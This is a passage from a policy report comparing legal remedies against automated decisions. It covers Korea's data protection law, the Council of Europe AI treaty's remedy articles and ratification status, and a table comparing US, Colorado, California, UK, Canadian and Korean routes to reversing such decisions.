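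A broader right in Korea's Personal Information Protection Act has applied since March 2024. People can refuse a fully automated decision that significantly affects their rights or duties, and the organisation must then drop it or have a human decide again. But they cannot refuse if the organisation relied on consent, a contract or a specific law, which covers many ordinary transactions. They can then ask only for an explanation or a review. It is impossible to say how well either law works without figures on how many decisions organisations have changed after such requests.

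### A treaty that is not yet in force

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Article 14 of the treaty requires countries to provide accessible and effective remedies when AI violates human rights. Affected people should be able to complain to an authority and get enough information to contest a decision that an AI system made or substantially informed. Article 15 requires effective procedural safeguards where AI significantly affects someone's rights.

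Both articles give countries a lot of discretion. Article 14 requires remedies only as far as a country's existing international obligations do, and in a form consistent with its own legal system. The treaty applies fully to public authorities and companies acting for them, but each country can choose how to address the risks from other private companies.

The EU ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). A later Council of Europe leaflet lists 21 signatories, including every member of the G7 group of large economies, but no other ratification. To take effect, the treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and the EU is not a member state. Britain has signed the treaty but not ratified it, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026).

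Even after this treaty takes effect, a person will not be able to complain to an international court under it, because member countries will monitor one another through a conference. Someone might persuade a national judge to interpret domestic law in light of the treaty's Article 14. To get an international ruling, they would still have to use the older European Convention on Human Rights, which has a court but requires people to try their national courts first.

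### Which routes have changed decisions?

| Route | Notice and reasons | Correction of data | Human review | Reversal | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US credit law | Yes | Yes | No | No duty to reconsider | Yes, through the courts |
| US due process | Yes | At a hearing | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |
| Colorado, from 2027 | Yes | Yes, but not scores | If commercially reasonable | Reviewer may reverse | No |
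| California, from 2027 | Notice, and reasons on request | Under general privacy law | Often, as an alternative to opting out | Reviewer may reverse | No |
| UK automated-decision rules | Yes | Under general data protection law | If no human was meaningfully involved | Reviewer may reverse | Yes, through the courts |
| Canadian directive | Yes | Through existing procedures | At higher impact levels | Through existing appeals | No |
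| South Korean credit law | On request | Yes | No general right | Recalculation, but no right to a loan | Through general law |
| Council of Europe treaty | Not in force | Not in force | Not in force | Not in force | Not in force |

Due process claims in the United States have the best record of reversals, because a judge can suspend a formula for everyone it affects. They protected care budgets in Idaho and ended Houston's use of scores that teachers could not check. American credit law has corrected far more individual records, but a corrected record does not guarantee a loan. Canadian courts have set aside decisions under general principles that apply equally to decisions made by human officials.

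The successful laws are also the oldest, so the comparison is partly unfair to Colorado and California, whose rules nobody has been able to use yet. People in Britain have had much longer to use theirs. In 2000, they gained a right under the Data Protection Act 1998 to have certain automated decisions reconsidered, but reported court cases about that right and its successors are still very rare. Organisations may have reversed many decisions on request, but they do not have to publish how often they do so.
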